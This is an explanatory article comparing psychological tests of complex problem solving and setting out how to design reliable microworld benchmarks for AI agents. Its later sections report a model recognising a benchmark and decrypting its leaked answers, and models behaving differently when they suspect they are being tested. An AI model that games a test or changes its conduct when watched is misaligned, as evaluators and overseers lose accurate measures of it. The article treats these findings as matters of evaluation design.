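Greiff and Martin accept that these tests look less like real life. But they regard such resemblance as face validity, meaning that a test appears to measure what it is supposed to. Running a simulated company may look like management even if people who do it well would make poor managers.

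Kretzschmar (2017), in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough*, argues that this comparison of the two kinds of test is unfair. In the three-simulation study, Süß had also removed the part of performance that came from what people learned about each simulation. Nobody had done the same for the small systems, where scores for finding out how a system works correlate at 0.83 to 0.93 with scores for controlling it. If someone did, little might be left of their common ability either.

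The approach nevertheless spread quickly. PISA 2012 used interactive problems of this kind in more than 40 countries. According to Schoppek and Fischer, studies typically found that MicroDYN scores explained 5% of the differences in school grades beyond what fluid intelligence explained.

### What the small systems leave out

Schoppek and Fischer argue that MicroDYN has few of the features that define complex problems, because its outputs rarely affect one another, its goals never conflict, and four control steps are too few for the system's own dynamics to have much effect. A Tailorshop player also has to decide which of about 20 figures to ignore, a skill that a system with three inputs barely tests.

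Dörner and Funke judge a test by whether it produces the behaviour that drew psychologists to complex problems, such as the emergency reaction. A three-minute exercise with a few variables is unlikely to overwhelm anyone enough to trigger that reaction. Funke had earlier warned that minimal complex systems might become "minimal valid systems".

Researchers later changed the approach's name from "minimal complex systems" to "multiple complex systems", which also covered a wider range of tasks. Dörner and Funke consider the change important because the new name presents a set of simple tasks as a measure of how people handle complexity.

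Another concern is that the items are too similar. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, note that changing one input at a time solves nearly every MicroDYN item. In one study, scores for using this strategy and scores for finding out how the systems worked correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so the two were practically the same. Funke and colleagues suspect that MicroDYN is a "bloated specific", a narrow skill that looks like a broad ability because the test measures it repeatedly with similar items. A test that depends on one strategy is also easy to train for, which matters if schools or employers use the scores to select people.

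Greiff and his co-authors replied that tests in which people complete a pattern of shapes also use items that resemble one another, yet few psychologists would call them bloated. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because such tests measure fluid ability, which, as *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* points out, has a record of predicting success in education and work. MicroDYN would need a similar record, and it would have to improve on the predictions that reasoning tests already provide.

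Schoppek and Fischer propose treating complex problem solving as a competency, which is a collection of knowledge and skills that a person may have only in part. A manager, for example, has to analyse causes, plan ahead and weigh conflicting goals, and may be good at one of these but bad at another. On this view, scores on two simulations may correlate weakly because the simulations require different skills, so a low correlation doesn't show that either is a bad test.

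They also showed how little a correlation reveals about the process behind a score. They simulated people working through a four-step problem. Motivation determined the chance of starting each step, and intelligence determined the chance of completing it. Nothing else except luck affected the result, yet motivation and intelligence together explained only 17% of the differences in performance. A researcher who saw only that figure might look for another ability to explain the rest, even though there was none.

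### Is less more?

Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2015), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They gave German university students one scored run of the Tailorshop and 24 tasks from three small-system tests. Of these tasks, 22 came from MicroDYN and a similar test, Genetics Lab. The other two came from MicroFIN, whose systems switch between a limited number of states, as a ticket machine does.

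The small-system tests agreed more closely with one another than with the Tailorshop, even when Greiff and colleagues controlled for reasoning. The results for predicting school grades were less consistent but partly favoured the small-system tests. Greiff and colleagues concluded that these tests had greater construct validity, meaning they were better measures of the ability in question.

Kretzschmar published objections in 2017, as did Funke and colleagues, although Kretzschmar had helped develop MicroFIN and Funke the small-system approach. The most obvious objection is that one run of one large simulation was compared with 24 small tasks. Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017) acknowledged this limitation in their reply, *Sometimes More is Too Much*, but called repeated Tailorshop runs impractical because each takes about an hour and people learn from the previous one. However, Süß and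 Kretzschmar's students had managed two runs of about 50 minutes on the same day, with a different factory each time. Two runs are still far fewer than 24 tasks, but they would have made the comparison fairer.

Greiff and colleagues scored each month of the Tailorshop as a separate test item, although a player who sets up the company perfectly in the first month could do nothing afterwards and still score well every month. Funke and colleagues argued that this makes the score look more reliable than it is. Researchers correct a correlation for noise by dividing it by the square root of the reliability, so overestimating the reliability makes the correction too small. Funke and colleagues suspected this was why the Tailorshop's corrected correlation with reasoning was only 0.24, when two similar studies had found 0.76 and 0.86.

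Greiff and colleagues replied that they had used the monthly change in the company's value, as recommended by Danner and colleagues, who included Funke and Holt. Danner's group had made the recommendation after finding that these changes were uncorrelated from month to month. The reply is a fair defence of the choice, but it doesn't show that the months are independent tests of skill, since a machine bought in one month still affects profits in later ones.

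Yet inflated reliability probably can't explain the low correlation either. The estimated reliability would have to be ten times the real one to lower the correlation from 0.76 to 0.24. Other differences between the studies, such as their intelligence tests, may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a Tailorshop score so weakly related to reasoning doesn't represent large simulations in general well.

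Kretzschmar also objected that people in the small-system tests answered questions about what they had learned and then had to control the system, while Tailorshop players were not asked such questions. Answering them can make people think about how the variables are connected and so improve their control. He also believed that the Tailorshop players had no chance to explore, but Greiff and colleagues clarified that they did.

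The two sides also disagreed about what the agreement among the small-system tests proves. Funke and colleagues called the reasoning circular, because three tests of one type naturally agree more with one another than with a test of a different type. Greiff and colleagues responded with a new analysis of how strongly tasks from different tests were related, relative to tasks from the same test. The ratios were 0.60 to 0.76 between small-system tests and 0.24 to 0.45 between those tests and the Tailorshop. This confirms the pattern, but the small-system tests could agree either because they measure complex problem solving well or because they all measure a narrower skill.

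An outside criterion could distinguish between these explanations, but school grades did not. With reasoning controlled for, science grades correlated 0.13 with MicroDYN scores and 0.12 with Tailorshop scores. MicroFIN had the highest correlation, 0.22, with only two tasks, which hardly supports the idea that a good test needs many. Kretzschmar compared the average for the three small-system tests (0.18) with the Tailorshop's 0.12, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

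Greiff and colleagues argued that controlling for reasoning puts the better test at a disadvantage. If solving complex problems involves a lot of reasoning, a good measure of it should overlap strongly with reasoning tests and lose more when researchers remove that overlap. This argument is logically sound, but it also means that much of the small systems' advantage comes from something an ordinary reasoning test already measures.

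### Predicting grades and jobs

School grades are an odd standard for judging a test of managing complex systems. Schoppek and Fischer note that grades combine many kinds of work and that teachers award them on different principles, in which problem solving probably plays a minor part. Greiff and colleagues agree that grades may not be the ideal criterion and call for research on success at work.

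The results from working adults are modest. In a study that Funke and colleagues cite, MicroDYN and MicroFIN scores were not significantly related to the complexity of people's jobs. The scores explained about 2% of the variation in people's yearly training days after the researchers controlled for general mental ability. In another study, small-system scores explained about 1% of the variation in wages beyond what other factors explained.

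The Tailorshop did somewhat better. Danner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between its scores and ratings of job performance after controlling for reasoning, and the psychologist Martin Kersting found one of 0.29. These results don't prove that the Tailorshop is the better predictor, because no study in this group gave both kinds of test to the same workers, and a supervisor's rating is a different outcome from a wage.

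According to Süß and Kretzschmar, Kersting predicted the job performance of police officers over 20 months from intelligence tests, two simulations and a test of what the officers had learned from the simulations. Together, these explained about a quarter of the differences in performance. Intelligence uniquely accounted for 7.3% of the differences, simulation performance for 3.9% and acquired knowledge for 3.0%. The rest of the explained part can't be credited to any one measure because the measures overlapped. Simulation performance and acquired knowledge therefore each added a little to what the intelligence tests could predict.

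Such small gains are common in research on hiring. Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?*, recalls a series of papers in which adding tests of specific abilities to a measure of general ability rarely improved predictions of job performance. He thinks these papers led psychologists to lose interest in specific abilities too soon, and recommends checking how well skills such as complex problem solving predict a wide range of outcomes. How well people handle an unexpected crisis might be a more informative outcome than their salary.

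Herrmann, Beckmann and Kretzschmar wrote in *The role of learning in complex problem solving using MicroDYN* (2023) that it was still an open question which traits explain people's performance in complex problems.

### Reliability, realism and names

The dispute lasted partly because each kind of test had a strength the other lacked. Small systems give repeatable scores but leave out much of what managers struggle with. A realistic simulation includes more of it, but the score from a single run is noisy. More runs make the score more reliable but don't make the task more realistic. Adding delays and conflicting goals can make it more realistic, but the result of a single run may still depend heavily on luck.

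Agents' scores also need to be consistent across runs and to generalize across worlds. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs of CEO-BENCH ranged from a large profit to bankruptcy, so a single run could have made it look excellent or hopeless. Agents are easier to retest than people because erasing an agent's notes prevents it from learning from its last attempt. But fifty runs of the Tailorshop would show only how well an agent manages that simulated shirt factory. People's scores in the Tailorshop and two other large simulations were only weakly related, so several different worlds are needed to support a claim about managing complex systems in general.

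A test's name doesn't settle what it measures either. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* distinguishes at least three uses of "complex problem solving". PISA arguably treats it as ordinary problem solving with harder questions. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses it for a skill that jobs require, rated on a scale from laying out tools to planning emergency relief for a large city. The German tradition uses it for handling opaque, changing systems. Psychologists also use nearly the same words to define fluid ability, which they consider a different ability, as the capacity to solve "novel, complex problems".

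Researchers continue to extend the term "complex problem solving." *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving* (2025) presents the puzzle game Sokoban as a test of the planning and execution stage, with results from 1,145 Chinese students. The player pushes boxes around a maze to marked squares. The whole maze is visible, and nothing moves unless the player moves it. The game may be a good test of planning, but a high score can't show whether someone would notice that the Tailorshop's machines are wearing out.

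## Designing runs that support a conclusion

An agent can score well in a simulated factory because it manages well, because its training data included the factory's equations, or because it guessed what the examiner wanted to see. The score alone doesn't show which. To find out, a test builder has to change one thing at a time and run the test again.

### When the agent already knows the simulation

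Long and colleagues note that many management courses use the beer game, and the Tailorshop's equations are published. A language model's training data probably covers both, so the model may count goods on order in the beer game only because it learned that players usually forget them.

An agent with web access can also look up the test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. In some runs, the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Microworlds have the same weakness if they include a real search engine, as the first Vending-Bench did.

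The usual remedy is to rename the variables and change the numbers. Renaming isn't enough, because an agent may recognise the sugar factory from its behaviour alone. Suppose the builder changes the factory's equation to

output = 3 × workers − previous output

with workers still in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. To get from 6,000 tons to 9,000, the player now needs 500 workers. An agent that remembers the old rule, "hire halfway between the last output and the target", hires 700 or 800. That pushes output to its maximum of 12,000 tons, and the same rule then keeps it there.

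Changing the numbers can also change the difficulty. A player who always makes the best move would hit the target on about 83% of turns in the original factory but only 78% in this one, because each extra hundred workers now changes output by 3,000 tons instead of 2,000. The builder therefore has to rerun the reference policies before concluding that a lower score means the agent had memorised the answer.

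Changing names and numbers separately helps show what the agent relies on. If new names alone lower the score, the agent was relying on what the names suggested, which may be ordinary business knowledge. If the agent does badly only when familiar names come with new numbers, it was probably applying a remembered solution.

Another protection is to keep the test worlds secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests report top scores only on task sets they haven't published. A builder can also generate new worlds on demand. In *STOCKTAKE*, any whole number can serve as a seed, which fixes 26 weeks of problems in advance. The program sorts these worlds by how the problems overlap and discards those in which its two reference policies cost nearly the same. The benchmark's 50 worlds were chosen from a pool of 200 before any agent had played them.

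New seeds prevent a model from relying on memorized numbers, but it can still use strategies it has read about. *STOCKTAKE* explains that waiting for port congestion to clear before ordering is a costly mistake, and a model that has read this can apply it in any new world. A builder could check for this by adding worlds in which waiting is the right choice.

### The software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. About 37 percentage points therefore depended on the harness, the program around the model.

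The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort setting, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one.

The standard harness lets testers compare models on equal terms, and the adapted one shows what a customer using the provider's own tools might get, but neither figure is the model's true ability. The choice of harness matters a great deal in a test of delayed side effects, because it determines what information the agent still has about its action when the effects appear.

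Instructions can matter as much. Bansal and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on the business they used for development in SMB Bench, the produce-buying simulation. They told it to send no more than about 15 tool calls at once and to do its arithmetic in the database. Neither instruction was about produce or customers, but the share of quarters the model completed rose from 58% to 100%, and its average result improved from a loss of $15,188 to a loss of $967.

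About half of that gain came from avoiding crashes, since an unfinished quarter counted as a $25,000 loss. The averages come from only 12 and 6 runs, but a builder who tried only the first set of instructions would have badly underestimated how well the model could buy.

Identical software doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. SMB Bench limited the size of notebook entries for every model, and the error message included instructions for splitting a long entry. Gemini 4 Argon recovered on the same day from only 44% of its 1,949 rejected entries, while the other models recovered from between 91% and 100% of theirs, so the failure was partly the model's own. A few runs with a higher limit would show how much profit the failure cost.

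Running each model in two harnesses is a reasonable minimum. If the ranking of two models reverses when the harness changes, the builder should report the result as a comparison of model and harness combinations rather than of models alone.

### When the agent suspects a test

Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that the customers' complaints in its vending machine simulation were traps. Such suspicion affects the score only if it changes what the agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws the same distinction for another Claude model. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% figure doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

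*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas one would expect models that behave better when tested to do better there. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

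A small experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tempted Claude models to take a shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the two results may not conflict. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

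An agent that misjudges the purpose of a microworld test can look like a poor manager. If it thinks the test measures profit, it may ignore its customers, and if it suspects the test measures side effects, it may protect everyone from the first day. A builder can measure this effect by randomly assigning each run one of four openings: no mention of a test, a statement that this is a test, a statement that it measures profit, or a statement that it measures attention to late consequences.

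The builder should compare runs by the opening they received, not by whether the agent voiced suspicion. A string of odd events, for example, may make the agent suspicious and also change the run's result. Agents' written reasoning is also an incomplete record, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

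Matched worlds also give some protection against the effects of suspicion. If suspicion makes an agent equally cautious in both versions, the extra caution cancels out when the builder compares them. The effect doesn't cancel out if suspicion makes the agent search harder for a hidden mechanism, because only one version has a mechanism to find.

Realism may keep the agent from suspecting a test. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts its tests from real conversations with identifying details removed. SMB Bench comes close to this realism for a business. It fits hourly demand patterns to public retail data and uses a workflow that Bansal and colleagues checked with wholesalers. However, realism conflicts with the remedy for recall. A factory that makes "variable 7" from "variable 3" gives the agent nothing to remember, but it plainly looks like a test.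 A builder with enough resources should run both kinds of world. Otherwise, the choice should depend on whether suspicion or recall would do more to undermine the intended conclusion.

### Comparing agents with people

In the first Vending-Bench, one person played once, while each model played five times. Backlund and Petersson also compare worst results, where the person comes first, though they point out that the human result is a single sample. If a person and a model were equally good, one human run would still beat the worst of five model runs five times out of six.

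The runs also covered different lengths of time. OpenAI's o3-mini finished an average of $63 ahead of the person, but it kept selling for an average of 86 days, while the person's game covered only 67. Per day of selling, the person gained about $5.13 and o3-mini about $4.73. Comparing everyone's net worth on day 67 would have been fairer. The comparison was otherwise careful, since the person used the same tools through a chat window.

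A builder who compares agents with human players in the beer game also needs a well-tuned ordering rule for comparison, because adding more people doesn't necessarily make the comparison group better. Long and colleagues used more than 100 students and cite earlier studies in which students and experienced managers got comparable results. That makes the students reasonable stand-ins for managers, but both groups may play badly.

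ARC-AGI-3 has a much larger human group, about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize didn't select for puzzle-solving ability. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so on hard levels it is probably stricter than a typical person's performance. For the earlier ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task and at least two solved it, so as many as eight of ten people could have failed a task that counts as solvable by people.

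People and agents also need comparable tools. In one harness, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A builder with little money for participants can reuse published human data. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a large project in which several research groups had repeated well-known management experiments at different sites. They gave the models the participants' original instructions and generated as many simulated responses as there were human ones.

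They also compared whole sets of responses using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the responses in one set would have to move to match the other. Suppose three people order 0, 10 and 20 cases, and three agents each order 10. The averages are identical, but two of the agents' orders would have to move by 10, so the distance is 20 divided by three, or about 6.7. An evaluator who compared only averages would miss the person who ordered nothing and the one who ordered twice as much as needed.

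### Isolating the delayed effect

If an agent earns less in a world with a delayed side effect than in one without it, the builder still has to show that the side effect caused the difference and that a competent manager could have reduced the damage. Bansal and colleagues screened their tasks for this before finalizing the benchmark. They began with 42 candidates (seven versions of each of six businesses) and kept 18.

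The versions of a business had to match byte for byte in everything the agent could see on the first day. If an account's description differed even slightly in the customer-loss version, the agent could respond to that clue, and the builder would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned from experience.

A hidden mechanism also had to do enough damage. A buyer who ignored it had to lose at least 0.25% of normal sales in at least four of the six businesses. Since a competent buyer keeps about 3% of sales as profit, that is a twelfth of the profit. Four mechanisms failed:

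| Hidden change | Median damage, share of sales | Businesses with enough damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest supplier becomes unreliable | 3.22% | 6 of 6 | Kept |
| Accounts order less after shortfalls | 1.90% | 6 of 6 | Kept |
| Outside demand drops | 0.24% | 2 of 6 | Rejected |
| Goods spoil sooner | 0.20% | 1 of 6 | Rejected |
| Supplier's quality falls | 0.16% | 2 of 6 | Rejected |
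| Walk-in shoppers react | 0.06% | 0 of 6 | Rejected |

The seventh version is the normal one and serves as the control. The mechanism had to have a minimum effect because an agent may be right to ignore one that makes almost no difference. It also had to have a feasible remedy, because otherwise an agent that understood the problem would do no better than one that didn't.

Finally, Bansal and colleagues checked whether blind habits, generous default settings or chance differences between the matched versions could look like adaptation. None of the tasks they kept produced such a false positive.

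The development runs show why habits are a problem. When Bansal and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B to protect every customer from the first day and to hold smaller stocks, its result improved by $10,616 in the customer-loss version but fell by $9,346 in the normal version. These figures come from a handful of runs, and two instructions changed at once. Still, a test with only the customer-loss version would have rewarded the habit without showing the loss in the normal version.

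Screening of this kind limits the conclusions the results can support. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they selected mechanisms with a measurable effect on profit, so their benchmark isn't a fair sample of what happens in a shop. An agent that handles these two mechanisms well might still miss the many small delayed effects that occur in an ordinary month.

Matched worlds also need the same random events after the first day. These events can easily diverge if the program takes all its random numbers from one list. If each customer uses up a number and an agent serves one more customer in one version, every later event changes. *STOCKTAKE* avoids this with a fixed script of events. In a world that reacts to the agent, the builder can give each process its own list, with a separate entry for each day.

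Even well-matched worlds can't show adaptation in an agent that has no room to change. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had already protected every account by day 14, so it couldn't increase its protection later. A builder could avoid this by making protection unavailable for the first two weeks, so that every agent sees the effect before it can respond.

### How many runs are enough

Qwen3.8-27B's average profit on the test business was $1,489 higher after training, with a standard error of $1,133. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Researchers usually want a difference to be at least about two standard errors before they trust it, and this one was 1.3.

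The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For $1,489 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to fall to about $745. Bansal and colleagues had 12 quarters for each policy (the trained and the untrained model), so the number needed is

12 × (1,133 / 744.5)² = 27.8

or 28 quarters per policy. This assumes that the difference and the spread of results stay the same.

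Twenty-eight is a minimum. If the true difference were exactly $1,489, chance would push the estimate below two standard errors in about half of all such experiments. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the difference should be about 2.8 standard errors:

| Quarters per policy | Standard error | $1,489 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $1,133 | 1.3 |
| 28 | $742 | 2.0 |
| 55 | $529 | 2.8 |

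The individual results suggest a way to use fewer quarters. The 12 quarters consist of four in each version of the business, and the supplier-shock quarters vary far more than the others. The untrained model's losses in them ranged from $3,563 to $13,913. These quarters account for more than 80% of the uncertainty in the difference. Adding nine quarters per policy, all of them supplier-shock quarters, would bring the standard error down to about $742 with 21 quarters instead of 28. The calculation relies on spreads estimated from four runs each, so a cautious builder would add a few more.

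Another common way to reduce the number of runs needed is to compare runs that share a random seed, which removes luck that affects both policies. But pairing the published results by seed gives a standard error of about $1,290, slightly larger than without pairing. Much of the luck apparently came from variation in the models' own decisions, which can also make runs of the beer game differ when customer demand is identical.

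The number of runs depends partly on the budget. At list prices, one SMB Bench quarter cost $213 with GPT-6 Astra and $1 with Claude Haiku 5.5, so 28 quarters would cost about $6,000 with Astra and $28 with Haiku. Running more quarters reduces uncertainty only about this one business. To claim that training helps in businesses the model hasn't seen, Bansal and colleagues would need to test more businesses, even with fewer runs in each.

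### A test with six worlds

In a hypothetical test, an agent manages a machine for 52 steps. The machine earns 10 per step on its slow setting and 13 on its fast setting. A contract keeps the machine on fast for the first 12 steps, and after that the agent chooses the setting at each step.

Income falls by 6 during the first 12 steps. In the side-effect version, the fast setting causes this because each step on fast lowers income by 1 for six steps, starting 0, 3 or 6 steps later. The other version has no side effect. Instead, a competitor causes a fall of the same size at the same time, and income stays down whatever the agent does. Two causes and three delays make six worlds. With a delay of 3, the agent sees the same income in both versions: 13, 13, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7.

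To find the cause, the agent has to switch to slow and wait. With a delay of 3, income then reads 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 10 if the fast setting was the cause, and stays at 4 if the competitor was. An agent that gives up after two steps sees the same two figures in both versions and may wrongly conclude that slowing down doesn't help.

The outcome counts only the agent's 40 free steps and compares them with leaving the machine on slow. In the competitor version each fast step gains 3. In the side-effect version it loses 3, because it earns 3 now and costs 6 later. Three reference policies give the scale:

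| Policy | Side effect | Competitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | −120 | 120 | 0 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then choose (delay 0) | 0 | 117 | 58.5 |
| Test, then choose (delay 3) | 0 | 108 | 54 |
| Test, then choose (delay 6) | 0 | 99 | 49.5 |

Any fixed habit averages zero, so it can't be mistaken for adaptation. The test-first policy runs the machine on slow until it can tell the two causes apart. Longer delays lower its score because it has to wait longer, so the builder should divide an agent's average score by this policy's average for the same delay. The policy also uses the fact that there are only two possible causes. Telling the agent this in half the runs would show how much the information matters.

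The side-effect scores include damage that occurs after step 52. If they didn't, a player who understood the machine could gain 3, 12 or 21 points, depending on the delay, by switching to fast just before the end. The longest delay would give the largest gain.

Four scores keep the possible failures apart:

- **Noticing:** whether the agent records the fall in income by step 12. A report of a fall before it begins is a false alarm.
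- **Attributing:** how often the agent finally blames the fast setting in the side-effect version, minus how often it does so in the competitor version.
- **Acting:** the share of the last 20 steps on slow in the side-effect version, minus the same share in the competitor version.
- **Outcome:** the agent's average over the two versions, divided by that of the policy that tests first.

An agent that always blames the fast setting gets zero for attributing, and one that always chooses slow gets zero for acting. The combinations support different conclusions:

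| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Attributing is good at delay 0 and poor at 3 and 6 | Delay makes the cause harder for the agent to find |
| Attributing is poor at every delay | The agent's main difficulty is finding causes, not delay |
| Attributing is good, acting is near zero | There is a knowing-doing gap |
| The agent mostly chooses slow in both versions | The agent is cautious but hasn't adapted |
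| Acting is good, attributing is poor | The agent responds to the effect, but its notes don't explain why |
| Attributing and acting are good, outcome is poor | The agent reached the right decision too late |

In the first case, the builder can check how long the agent stayed on slow before it decided. If its trials were shorter than the delay, telling it to wait at least seven steps should remove most of the difference.

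Comparing delays takes more runs than comparing the two versions at one delay. Suppose the builder records only whether each run ends with a correct diagnosis, and the agent is right about half the time. The builder then needs at least about 45 runs in each world, or 270 in all, to detect a 30-percentage-point change in the attributing score between delay 0 and delay 6 at two standard errors.

The builder could then repeat fewer runs with different names, a second harness and the four openings about testing. People could play the same 52 steps in a few minutes, so testing a human group of similar size would also be affordable.
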